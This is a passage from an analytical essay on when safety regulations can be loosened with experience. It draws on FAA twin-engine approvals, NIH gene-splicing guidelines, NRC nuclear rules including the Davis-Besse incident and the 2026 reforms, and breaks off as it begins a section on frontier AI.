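4. Any failures in testing had to be no worse or more frequent than the FAA would expect from aircraft it had already approved.
5. Boeing had to keep a system for reporting and correcting problems, which continued after airlines began using the aircraft.

The first 777s entered service in June 1995 with Pratt & Whitney engines. The FAA approved versions with General Electric and Rolls-Royce engines the following year. Each engine type went through at least its first year without a shutdown. Shutdown rates later peaked at 0.018 for Pratt & Whitney, 0.021 for General Electric and 0.016 for Rolls-Royce. The FAA wrote that the rates had stayed within the 0.02 limit, although its own figure for General Electric was slightly above it for a month.

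Engineers found significant design problems in all three engine types after approval. The Federal Register notice lists cracked housings, a failed bearing and a sheared oil-pump shaft, among other faults. Some would have caused a shutdown if circumstances had been less favorable or mechanics hadn't found them while doing other work. Other faults came from maintenance errors. In 1996, two engines shut down within six weeks, each time because workers had left a plastic shipping cap in an oil line.

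The FAA went back to the reports on the engines that had completed 3,000 simulated flights. When the manufacturers took those engines apart, they had found unusual conditions in some parts and classed them as minor. Similar conditions later caused shutdowns and diversions in service. Nobody had been required to work out how a slightly abnormal part might get worse. NASA's managers had similarly misinterpreted the evidence of damage to the shuttle's seals.

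The test flights were also mostly shorter than the flights the FAA was approving. Only 91 of the 1,000 flights in the original tests lasted two hours or more. Short flights include many takeoffs, when most shutdowns happen, but they are less likely to reveal a part that freezes after hours in very cold air.

In 2003 the FAA changed the tests for new versions of the 777. Manufacturers had to completely disassemble the test engine and analyze what each abnormal condition might lead to. They could use several aircraft and make fewer flights, but these had to include long cruises and diversions on one engine. The FAA also stopped describing the flights as a demonstration of reliability. By the rule of three, supporting a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours takes 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown, and 1,000 mostly short flights provide only a few thousand engine-hours.

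A short record without failures can be misleading, as a new version of the 737 showed. Boeing had completed many of the same tests, so the FAA agreed to consider approval for 120 minutes after 15,000 engine-hours. The fleet reached that total in April 1998 without a shutdown. By the rule of three, such a record can rule out only rates above 0.2 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, four times the limit for 120 minutes. The first shutdown came on May 9, before the FAA had finished its assessment, and five more followed by the end of July. The rate peaked at 0.085. The FAA approved the aircraft about a year after it entered service, when the fleet had more than 300,000 engine-hours and a rate of 0.020.

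If the FAA had worked a little faster that spring, it would have approved an engine that was about to exceed the limit. The agency maintained that it could still have used Boeing's reports to order repairs or withdraw approval in time. That is plausible, but the 737 fleet was growing so quickly that new failures appeared faster than engineers could correct the old ones. The 777 fleet was smaller and easier to manage.

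Early approval has since become common. SKYbrary's *Extended Range Operations*, an article in an aviation safety reference, reports that recent aircraft types have qualified before entering service. The 777 record supports this practice if the manufacturer already knows what caused earlier engines to fail and somebody can correct new problems quickly. It gives much less support for replacing service experience with tests when a machine has no close predecessor.

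### Who drafted the 2007 rule

For more than twenty years, the FAA allowed these flights under special permissions and guidance. In June 2000 it asked an advisory committee to turn those policies into regulations. The committee's working group had more than 50 members from airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions, groups supporting the families of accident victims, and US and foreign regulators. The group took two years to agree on a draft, which the FAA published almost unchanged for public comment in 2003.

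This gave industry engineers a large role, but unlike in the delegated certification that failed on the 737 MAX, members of the group had to persuade rivals and pilots, and outsiders could then object in public. One objection exposed a weakness in the consensus. Existing guidance required three generators on every twin-engine aircraft approved for these flights, but the draft required them only on aircraft going beyond 180 minutes, which the FAA described as a compromise that had allowed the group to agree. The Air Line Pilots Association protested, and the final rule restored the requirement for all newly approved aircraft.

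The rule also added requirements for passenger aircraft with three or four engines, which had previously faced few restrictions on long flights. Extra engines don't help with fires, sick passengers or sudden losses of cabin pressure. An aircraft that loses pressure has to descend to about 10,000 feet, where it burns more fuel. Boeing studied a four-engine aircraft on a 16-hour flight with normal fuel reserves and found that if it lost pressure between about 7 and 12.5 hours after takeoff, it could reach neither its origin nor its destination. Boeing had a commercial interest in this result because its 777 competed with the four-engine Airbus A340, but anyone with the aircraft's fuel figures could check the calculation.

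Under the new rule, airlines flying these aircraft more than 90 minutes from an airport had to carry enough fuel to reach one after such an emergency. Beyond 180 minutes, they also had to meet requirements for fire suppression and satellite voice communication. Operators replied that 35 years of safe flying had shown such rules to be unnecessary. The FAA answered that airlines were using more polar routes and that the US military had abandoned diversion airports such as Adak in the Aleutian Islands. The 35-year record came from flights near usable airports, so it was weak evidence about the safety of more remote routes.

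The operators won some concessions on cost. The FAA dropped a special maintenance program for aircraft with three or four engines and exempted cargo flights on those aircraft from most of the rule. International standards extended the approach to all large turbine aircraft in 2012.

### Gene splicing

Biologists who began moving genes between species in the early 1970s had no measure of risk comparable to a count of engine shutdowns. Nobody had fallen ill, and nobody knew what the first sign of danger would be. Many of the experiments used *E. coli*, a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. Some scientists feared that a strain carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape from a laboratory and spread.

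In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to postpone the experiments that worried the group most. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California the following February. They agreed that most work could resume if the precautions for each experiment matched its estimated danger. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines on this basis for the research it funded.

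The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, an ordinary laboratory where staff worked carefully, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks and filtered air. Biological containment used bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The lowest level, EK1, used the standard laboratory strain, K-12. In an EK2 strain, no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA outside the laboratory, and for EK3 researchers had to confirm this in animals or people.

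Scientists could exchange some physical containment (rated P1 to P4) for biological containment (rated EK1 to EK3), or the reverse. To work with random fragments of monkey or human DNA, they needed either P4 with an EK2 strain or P3 with an EK3 strain. NIH banned a few kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of altered organisms.

These levels were educated guesses, and they made some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard group that wanted to copy the human insulin gene took its work to a British military laboratory because it could not get into a P4 laboratory at home. It returned with a rat gene that had contaminated its samples.

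Several kinds of evidence allowed NIH to relax the guidelines. When volunteers swallowed K-12, it usually disappeared from their bodies within days. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that inserting foreign genes was very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. That same year, biologists discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a random piece of animal DNA was unlikely to produce a working protein in a bacterium.

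In a P4 laboratory, NIH scientists led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin also tried to cause infections with altered bacteria. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. In some tests using a bacterial virus as the carrier, two copies joined end to end caused infections when injected, though far less readily than polyoma itself. Supporters of looser rules found the results reassuring, while critics pointed out that the risk was not zero. Both were right, but the experiment suggested that working with the virus was more dangerous than working with its genes in bacteria.

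NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978, a few months before Rowe and Martin published their results. The revision lowered the required containment for most experiments, exempted some entirely and allowed exceptions to the bans. It also put more members of the public on the advisory committee. In 1980 NIH moved most work with K-12 to the lowest physical containment level. NIH later relaxed the guidelines further, but in 1982 it rejected a proposal to make them voluntary.

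Nobody set how many safe experiments would justify each of these steps, and such a number would have meant little because a laboratory might not notice a mild or delayed illness. The case for relaxing the rules rested mainly on reasons why the dangerous sequence of events was unlikely, and on experiments that tested those reasons. This can be better evidence about a rare catastrophe than years without an accident, but only where the reasons apply. Studies showing that K-12 dies outside the laboratory are not evidence about a microbe designed to live on crops. NIH approved a field trial of one such microbe in 1983, but a federal judge blocked it the next year for lack of an environmental review, and the microbe was not released in a field until 1987.

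### How rarely governments plan to revise rules

Officials often promise to review rules as knowledge improves. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programs that kept such promises and gathered new evidence for the review, as planned adaptation requires.

Of the 32 initiatives they examined, five qualified. They covered air quality standards, air safety, prescription drugs, human nutrition and animal nutrition. More than half failed to qualify because the researchers could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or because they did not change rules in substance. These included six promises of regular reviews and an FAA plan to ask the public for its "worst three" rules. Some of the remaining programs changed rules without collecting evidence about their effects, while others studied the effects but did not change the rules.

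The air quality program is the most complete example. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standards every five years. The agency often missed the deadline, and some reviews began only after lawsuits, but the reviews led it to tighten some standards and relax others. They also changed which particles the agency measured. Its early rules covered airborne particles of all sizes, but when studies linked smaller ones more strongly to illness, it focused first on those under 10 micrometers and later on those under 2.5.

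The survey can't show how common planned adaptation is, because the researchers found their cases through an old report and informal inquiries. They also classified some cases generously. They counted the drug program, which they called a weak form, and the air safety example, which is the NTSB's standing capacity to investigate crashes, with no scheduled review of any rule. Still, they were looking for successes and found few, which is decent evidence that such programs are unusual.

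McCray and colleagues suggest several reasons. An agency may find it hard to enforce a rule that everyone expects to change, and officials who change their minds look weak. Reviews also cost money that agencies would rather spend on new rules. Companies may prefer a bad but stable rule to a better one that disrupts their plans, while campaigners may fear losing to richer opponents each time a rule is reopened. Where the researchers traced the arrangement's origin, pressure had come from outside the agency, usually from Congress.

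In all five programs, the people who assessed the evidence were different from those who decided whether to change the rule. Regulation of twin-engine flights and gene splicing lacked such a clean separation. The FAA both assessed the shutdown record and granted the approvals, and NIH both funded gene-splicing research and regulated it. This probably mattered less at the FAA, because outsiders can easily count engine shutdowns. Critics had better grounds for suspicion at NIH, where so much depended on expert judgment.

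Expecting regulators to revisit a rule also gives people a reason to produce evidence. Manufacturers could sell more twin-engine planes for ocean routes if they reduced engine shutdowns. Before these flights began, the FAA considered 0.02 the lowest shutdown rate the industry could achieve, and rates have since fallen to 0.01 or lower. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because airlines want to avoid engine failures on every route, but the prospect of longer permitted flights very likely sped it up.

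*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, published in September 2026, proposes making this exception the default for new technologies. Arden Rowell and Jonathan Wiener (credited in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Next Frontier*) argue that regulators of new technologies start with little information, face continuing change, may face extreme outcomes, and must expect people to evade rules or turn against them. Periodic review suits the first two problems. For extreme outcomes, they advise regulators to specify the worst possibilities and then use scenarios to plan for them.

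They are right to treat extreme outcomes separately, because a review every five years may bring no new evidence about an event expected once in 1,000 years. Another paper in the same series, Steven Wegener's *Evidence-First Regulation*, proposes a learning plan and scheduled, nonbinding reviews for each rule. The learning plan could help, since officials would have to decide in advance what they hope to learn. Agencies accept nonbinding reviews more easily, but many of the promises in the 2010 survey were also nonbinding, and nobody could show that officials had kept them.

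### The parts of a rule that can loosen

A rule needs six parts for regulators to loosen it safely. The twin-engine rules had all six in at least some form, but the gene-splicing guidelines had clear versions of only a few.

| Part | Twin-engine flights | Gene splicing |
|---|---|---|
| Measure: what people count | Engine shutdowns in flight | Whether bacteria survive and pass on inserted genes |
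| Exposure: how much use they count it over | 250,000 engine-hours, then a year at 120 minutes | No fixed amount |
| Threshold: the result that allows the next step | 0.05, then 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | One cell in 100 million for EK2 strains, otherwise expert judgment |
| Step size: how far the rule moves at once | 60 to 75, 120 and 180 minutes | A lower containment level or an exemption for a class of experiment |
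| Monitoring: how people watch afterwards | A 12-month average and a report on each shutdown | Local safety committees and accident reports |
| Withdrawal condition: what brings the stricter rule back | A high rate leads to an investigation that can end approval | None fixed in advance |

The hardest part is choosing what to measure. The event has to happen often enough to count and lead to the catastrophe in a known way. Engine shutdowns were a nearly ideal measure of the risk from independent failures, but a poor measure of the risk from a single mistake affecting both engines, so the FAA needed separate rules for maintenance.

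The FAA also had a rare advantage in regulating twin-engine flights. It counted engine failures on all routes, so it could learn most of what it needed to know about an engine from flights that stayed close to an airport. The year at 120 minutes then tested what those flights could not, such as how well an airline planned and maintained its long routes. A regulator who can gather evidence only from the dangerous use itself has to loosen the rule in much smaller steps.

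Small steps limit the damage from misreading the evidence. If the shutdown rate stayed the same, raising the limit from 120 to 180 minutes would increase the risk of independent failures by half, while going straight from 60 minutes to ten hours would have multiplied it by ten.

A regulator could write the same six parts into a limit on the reservoir above the town. Suppose the water must stay at least three meters below the top of the dam. The owner may raise it by half a meter after two flood seasons at the current limit if seepage through the dam stays below five liters a second. The regulator's own inspector reads the gauges every week. If seepage passes eight liters a second, the owner must lower the water to the previous level within ten days and keep it there until engineers find the cause.

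An engineer would have to justify each of those numbers. Seepage readings would not help predict a flood large enough to pour over the top, so the regulator would have to calculate that risk separately and might forbid the last meter whatever the gauges showed. A dry year would not count as one of the two flood seasons, because the water would not have reached the level the owner was supposed to be testing.

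## How rules become stuck or are loosened too soon

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept some safety rules in force for years after experiments had shown that they were stricter than necessary. Yet in 2001 it let a plant in Ohio postpone an inspection while acid was eating through the reactor's lid. The NRC is now rewriting most of its reactor rules under a presidential deadline.

### Designing against a list of accidents

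Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Its early engineers couldn't estimate how often a reactor core would melt, so they listed the accidents they considered credible and required every plant to survive all of them. The worst on most lists was a sudden, complete break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. Designers had to assume that the plant lost outside electricity at the same moment and that one piece of safety equipment also failed.

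An inspector can check a design against a list of accidents without knowing how likely each one is. But the design then gets full protection against the accidents on the list and very little against any that were left off. Designers spent heavily to guard against a giant pipe break and much less to guard against small leaks like the one at Three Mile Island.

The AEC also made companies use pessimistic assumptions in their calculations. Under its 1974 rule on emergency cooling, the fuel's metal casing had to stay below 2,200°F after a pipe break, and companies had to assume that the fuel gave off 20% more leftover heat than the standard estimate. Government researchers then spent years testing these assumptions, partly by draining the cooling water from a small reactor in Idaho, and found that the fuel stayed much cooler than the official method predicted. In 1988 the NRC allowed realistic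 calculations, as long as companies accounted for the uncertainty in them.

This was a well-founded way to loosen a rule, because the temperature limit stayed the same and researchers had measured the excess margin, but it took 14 years.

### The 1975 study and its critics

The Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, offered a way to compare accidents instead of sorting them into two groups. Reviewers criticized its estimate of how often cores would melt, but its summary hurt its reputation more. The summary put the yearly chance of killing 1,000 people at about one in a million, both for 100 reactors and for meteorites. That comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident and left out later cancer deaths.

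The NRC withdrew its approval of the summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history from a group that promotes energy innovation, cites a later analysis that found the study had correctly predicted that such an accident would do little harm to people's health. The critics were right about the summary, but the withdrawal made regulators wary of a method that could have directed their attention to the more likely accidents.

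### New rules after Three Mile Island

After the accident, the NRC issued no operating licenses until February 1980. It tightened requirements for operators and emergency planning, put resident inspectors at every plant and began collecting data on how plants ran. The NRC issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978, according to Longstreth and colleagues.

Much of this was overdue, since operators had misread what was happening in the reactor and a presidential commission found that the NRC had concentrated on licensing and given safety too little attention. But in a 1981 survey, plant operators complained that the constant new orders and reports were distracting them from running their reactors safely.

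Companies had little reason to challenge a requirement they thought useless. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces about $1 million worth of electricity a day at $40 a megawatt-hour, so an owner will usually accept a $200,000 modification if arguing about it might keep the plant closed for a day. In 1994 the consulting firm Towers Perrin reported that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and that 41% of the plant employees it surveyed described retribution for refusing. Utilities had paid for the study, but the NRC's inspector general found the following year that inspectors had no clear idea how to focus on the most important safety issues.

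In 1997 Congress's auditors reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tolerating declining performance at some plants and not making owners fix known faults. The same year, the agency's inspector general criticized it for enforcing every requirement strictly, which focused attention on minor matters. Both criticisms could be correct, since an agency that treats all its rules as equally important may spend its time on paperwork and miss a failing pump.

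### How much of the cost came from regulation

Reactors became much more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s, and people still disagree about how much of the increase regulation caused. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), the economist Charles Komanoff found that the cost of building a given amount of nuclear capacity rose by 142% between 1971 and 1978, after inflation, while the cost for coal plants rose by 68%. Much of the increase therefore came before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and costs also rose for coal plants, which the NRC didn't regulate.

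Delay alone made reactors more expensive. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years from construction permit to operating license, and the second took 13. If a company spreads the same spending evenly over 13 years instead of six and pays 10% interest, it will owe about 50% more when the plant opens. New safety rules caused some of these delays. Others came from poor management, a shortage of money, or utilities slowing construction because electricity demand was lower than expected.

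Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, traced the increase in construction costs to particular parts of a plant. Indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, accounted for most of the rise between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the growing cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor. Regulation may also have contributed to the rest of the increase, because extra safety paperwork requires engineers and supervisors.

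Regulation was probably a major cause, but nobody has measured its share convincingly. The strongest complaint is about rules that changed during construction, because a builder who has to tear out a finished pipe pays for it twice. A strict rule that stays the same may cost less than a milder one that keeps changing.

### Deciding when a reactor is safe enough

Regulators can't tell whether rules are too strict without some idea of when a plant is safe enough. In 1986 the NRC adopted two numerical safety goals. A reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living within a mile already face, and no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer for people within ten miles. Americans then had about a 5-in-10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal allowed an additional annual risk of 5 in 10 million.

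NRC staff came to use a simpler stand-in, a core damage frequency of at most 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. If all of the country's roughly 94 reactors were exactly at that level, core damage would occur at one of them about once a century.

These goals give no extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. They limit the risk to each person, so they allow the same accident frequency near a city as in empty countryside. They also leave out the loss of homes and land. The accident at Fukushima forced more than 100,000 people from their homes but caused no quick deaths from radiation, so it would barely count against the first goal.

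In 1995 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it would use probabilistic risk assessment more widely, partly to reduce "unnecessary conservatism" in its rules. The policy was also meant to support new requirements where an assessment revealed a serious gap. It kept the older principle of several independent layers of protection, so that safety wouldn't depend on risk estimates alone.

### A small increase in estimated risk

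Regulatory Guide 1.174, published in 1998, sets out when a plant may make a change that slightly increases its estimated risk.

| Increase in core damage frequency | What the NRC normally does |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million per year | Considers the request, unless the plant's total seems well above 1 in 10,000 |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per year | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
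| More than 1 in 100,000 per year | Refuses to consider it |

The limits are ten times lower for accidents that would release a lot of radiation before people nearby could leave. The plant's operator must also keep adequate safety margins and layers of protection, follow the other rules unless it is asking for an exemption, and monitor the results.

Suppose a plant has two diesel generators for use when the grid fails. Its owner wants more time to repair them while the reactor is running, which would leave the plant with only one working generator for an extra 11 days a year. The grid fails 0.03 times a year, a generator fails one time in 20, and a complete loss of power has a 1-in-10 chance of damaging the core. With only one generator available, the yearly rate of core damage from power failures is

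0.03 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00015

With two available, suppose both fail together three times in 1,000, allowing for common causes. The rate is then 0.03 × 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.000009. The difference applies on only 11 days a year, so the increase is

(11 / 365) × (0.00015 − 0.000009) ≈ 0.0000042

or about 4 in a million. If the plant's total is 40 in a million, the owner can make the change under the middle row of the table. If the grid failed three times as often, the increase would be about 13 in a million and the NRC would normally refuse.

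Ten such changes would roughly double the plant's estimated risk, even though each would pass on its own. Under the guide, the NRC should therefore consider their cumulative effect, but this does not protect against a failure that the assessment leaves out.

The NRC used the same approach in its inspections. From 2000 it graded plants on measures such as unplanned shutdowns, and inspected those with good results less. In 2005 its staff also proposed relaxing the requirements for the largest and least likely pipe breaks, but the commission put the work aside after Fukushima and dropped the proposal in 2016.

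### The hole at Davis-Besse

In early 2001, engineers at a nuclear plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the metal tubes, called nozzles, that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack went all the way around a nozzle, the pressure inside the vessel could blow the nozzle out. In August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the owners of similar plants about their inspections and wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year.

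FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio, wanted to wait until a refueling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by December 31, but the agency never issued it. FirstEnergy agreed to shut down on February 16, and the NRC accepted that date partly because it estimated that the additional risk was small.

The estimate covered the chance that a cracked nozzle would fly out. It relied on FirstEnergy's account of earlier inspections, but boric acid deposits from the cooling water had hidden part of the lid during those inspections. Courts later convicted two former employees of misleading the NRC.

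In March 2002 workers repairing a nozzle found that leaking acid had dissolved a hole about six inches deep in the lid. Only a stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, was still holding back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch, and it had begun to bulge. Nobody was hurt, but the plant stayed closed for two years, at a cost of about $600 million.

Congress's auditors concluded in 2004 that the risk estimate was flawed and too low, but still exceeded the level the NRC generally accepted. The agency's inspector general found that a wish to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision, though the NRC's chairman disputed this. The NRC later estimated the chance of core damage during the year before the shutdown at about 6 in 1,000, which is 600 times the largest increase the guide normally allows.

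The extra six weeks added only a little to the danger, because the hole had been growing for years. Rust had been clogging the filters on the plant's radiation monitors since 1999, and workers had gone from changing them monthly to every other day. The people who saw this treated it as a maintenance nuisance.

Postponing the Davis-Besse inspection was still a bad way for the NRC to relax a requirement, because the inspection was the main way anyone would have found out that the risk estimate was wrong. By contrast, when the FAA allowed longer flights over the ocean, it kept counting engine shutdowns and could withdraw its approval.

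### The case for Executive Order 14300

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), published in the Federal Register, says that the United States authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but that only two of those authorized since then have entered commercial service. The order blames the NRC for guarding against very remote risks without properly weighing the downsides of doing so, including pollution from the power plants that people use instead. It also objects that the NRC bills applicants by the hour, which gives the agency a reason to work slowly.

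The order gave the NRC nine months to propose the new rules and 18 months, until November 23, 2026, to finish them. Once the rules are in place, the agency must decide whether to approve a new reactor within 18 months.

The order is right to include pollution in the comparison, since avoiding nuclear power has also killed people. Its count of reactors is weaker evidence, because it doesn't separate applications that regulators delayed from plants that nobody wanted to build. Longstreth and colleagues note that American utilities had stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, but companies finished only two of them, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia. Cheap natural gas and high construction costs stopped most of the others. Regulation may have added to those construction costs.

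### Part 53 and the rules that followed

Part 53, the first major rule issued after the order, had begun with a 2019 law. The NRC (2026) issued the rule in March as an optional way to license any type of reactor. The existing rules were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers using molten salt or gas have had to ask for exemptions from requirements that make no sense for their designs.

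Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, argues that regulators wrote the old rules when they knew less and had poorer methods of analysis. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), officials expect reviews to take at most 18 months and applications to cost at most half as much. The NRC took more than five years to write Part 53. It gave the public four months to comment and revised parts that developers had called unusable.

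Part 53 depends much more on probabilistic risk assessment than the older rules do. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that applicants propose their own measures of risk and use the assessment to decide which equipment needs the strictest treatment. The assessment must cover hazards from new fuels and coolants. This approach could work well for a design whose worst accident would be small. But Regulatory Guide 1.174 was meant for small changes to plants that had run for decades, while Part 53 will often apply to reactors with hardly any operating record, for which risk estimates are least reliable.

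In July 2026 the NRC proposed changes covering almost every stage of a plant's life. Nieh said the proposal removes "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (NRC, 2026), the same complaint the agency had made in its 1995 policy. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* counts 17 measures in 553 pages. They include longer license renewals, simpler design changes during construction and a new definition of the accidents a plant must be able to survive, meant to focus on "credible, realistic risks."

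The public had 45 days to comment on all this, while the NRC was also taking comments on several other rules. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a September proposal to match earthquake requirements more closely to a plant's risk, reduce routine reporting and change how the NRC adds requirements for existing plants. The public had 30 days to comment on it. Nieh expected the commission to consider the final version of the July rule around the end of the year or early in 2027, after the president's deadline.

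Even groups that favor nuclear power have asked for more care. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* says many of the changes would improve licensing but need safeguards. It also asks the NRC to publish the commissioners' votes and what the staff sends them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) goes much further in its criticism, arguing that a separate security proposal would let owners save money by weakening their plants' protection against attack.

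### Borrowed tests and faster hearings

In October the NRC finished a rule that lets companies use results from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has already tested. Supporters told the agency that the usual process was slow and expensive. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that opponents, including the Oregon Department of Energy, feared that secret data and different safety standards would weaken civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently and added wording to say that its safety standards had not changed.

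The text of the NRC's rule partly supports that reply, since it requires applicants to show how the earlier approval meets the NRC's requirements and to account for any change in the design, site or hazards. Reusing good test data is sensible, and a demonstration reactor can show that the pumps and controls work. But a year of operation without a serious failure can rule out only failure rates above about three a year, so it provides very little evidence about rare accidents.

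The quality of the borrowed approvals also matters. The Energy Department has rewritten its own nuclear rules, which it expects to help make safe, advanced reactors a reality (Brumfiel, 2026). In November the House passed a bill that would make the department disclose more about its approvals (Keith, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*, 2026). Outsiders will need that information to judge how much credit the approvals deserve. NRC guidance for applicants who want to use them already took effect on November 23 (The Vanguard USA, *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI*, 2026).

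A second final rule, published on November 3, speeds up hearings in which people challenge a license. It sorts cases into three tracks and sets strict deadlines for decisions (National Law Review, 2026). The NRC expects to finish most standard cases in about 11 to 13.5 months. The agency left the basic test for admitting an objection unchanged and dropped a plan to limit which non-lawyers could represent challengers. Both decisions suggest that public comments had some effect.

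### Fewer people to find problems

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, reviews the NRC's work on reactor safety. In 1956 it said there wasn't enough information to conclude that Fermi 1, a new type of reactor planned near Detroit, could run safely. The NRC's predecessor, the AEC, approved construction anyway, and the following year Congress required the committee by law. Fermi 1 later had a cooling problem that melted two fuel assemblies, though no radiation escaped.

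On November 17, 2026, the NRC published a rule that narrows the committee's work to what the law requires and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The Vanguard USA (2026) lists what the committee would lose:

- automatic review of license renewals;
- its review of the NRC's safety research every three years;
- its power to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days.

The rule takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant objections by December 17.

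The committee's chairman supports the change and says it reflects the committee's mission, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Longstreth and colleagues warn against changing the NRC too much at once, but they too recommend that the committee focus on new and high-risk issues. Experts have limited time, and routine renewals may not be the best use of it.

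Ending the research reviews and the power to recommend rules is harder to justify, because these let the committee raise problems nobody has asked it about. The NRC estimates the whole change will save about $390,000 a year. The $600 million loss at Davis-Besse would cancel more than 1,500 years of those savings. The committee didn't prevent that loss, but the comparison shows how little additional risk would outweigh the benefit. The problem at Davis-Besse, a corroding lid on an old reactor, also might not have seemed "novel."

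The NRC is losing experts too. FedScoop reports that staff turnover is unusually high and that the White House has proposed a budget that would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people. ProPublica reports that staff from the president's cost-cutting team have been revising nuclear rules, and that NRC veterans say the agency is "no longer independent."

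Losing staff could also defeat the aim of faster licensing. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission's caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by half, and the average time to get a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Under an 18-month limit, overworked reviewers can't take that long, so they will be under pressure to approve applications after less checking.

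### Separating evidence from policy

The reforms rest on very different kinds of support.

| Change | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Simpler design changes during construction | Experience of building Vogtle 3 and 4 |
| Longer license renewals | Operating experience and data on how plants age |
| Part 53 | Engineering arguments that the old rules don't fit new designs |
| Credit for reactors tested elsewhere | Test results, usually from short periods of use |
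| Faster hearings and the 18-month limit | A presidential deadline |
| Narrower advisory committee | A presidential order, partly following existing practice on renewals |

A policy choice isn't necessarily a bad one. Elected officials may decide that the country should accept slightly more risk for cheaper electricity, but they should say so, estimate the added risk, and not present the decision as an engineering finding.

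The NRC's plan to drop the "as low as reasonably achievable" standard for radiation mixes the two. The standard requires plants to keep reducing exposure below the legal limits wherever practical. It follows from the linear no-threshold model, under which even a tiny dose carries a proportionally tiny risk of cancer. NRC officials say that decades of experience show the standard causes excessive caution at very low doses, but they would keep the existing limits.

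Regulators can learn from experience that the standard is expensive, but they can't conclude from the record of a few plants that low doses are harmless, because any extra cancers would be hard to detect. In 2021 the NRC rejected three petitions to abandon the linear model. Richardson and colleagues (2023) then found, in a study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in three countries, that deaths from solid cancers rose with the dose. The NRC could still argue, without disputing the model, that plants spend too much on reducing trivial exposures.

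### Signs to look for

A rule may be stuck if:

- the regulator keeps granting the same exemption, as it did for reactors that don't use water for cooling;
- experiments have contradicted one of its assumptions, but the assumption stays in the rule;
- companies spend the most on the equipment that matters least in the regulator's own risk estimates;
- the regulator has started to revise it several times and never finished;
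- officials can't name any result that would persuade them to relax it.

A regulator may be loosening a rule without evidence if:

- the date for relaxing it came first and the studies are supposed to fit;
- the change delays or cancels the inspections that could show it was a mistake;
- officials report how much money it will save but don't estimate how much risk it will add;
- they reverse a scientific judgment without pointing to new data;
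- inspectors and outside reviewers are losing their jobs or powers at the same time;
- nobody has said what would bring the stricter rule back.

A rule can show signs both of being stuck and of being loosened too soon. Nuclear plant operators have complained for years about the cost of reducing tiny radiation doses. The NRC now proposes to stop requiring these reductions, five years after it refused to abandon the model behind the requirement. It could test the change by first relaxing the standard at a few plants, publishing the workers' doses, and restoring the old requirement if doses rose by more than a stated amount.

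## Whether rules for frontier AI can loosen with experience

A cooling pump at a nuclear plant may run for decades, so what engineers learned about it in 2006 is still useful in 2026, but AI developers often replace their best models within months. A regulator who wants to relax an AI rule as experience accumulates, as the FAA did with its rules for twin-engine airliners, has to decide how far experience with one model applies to the next.

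### How a service record goes out of date

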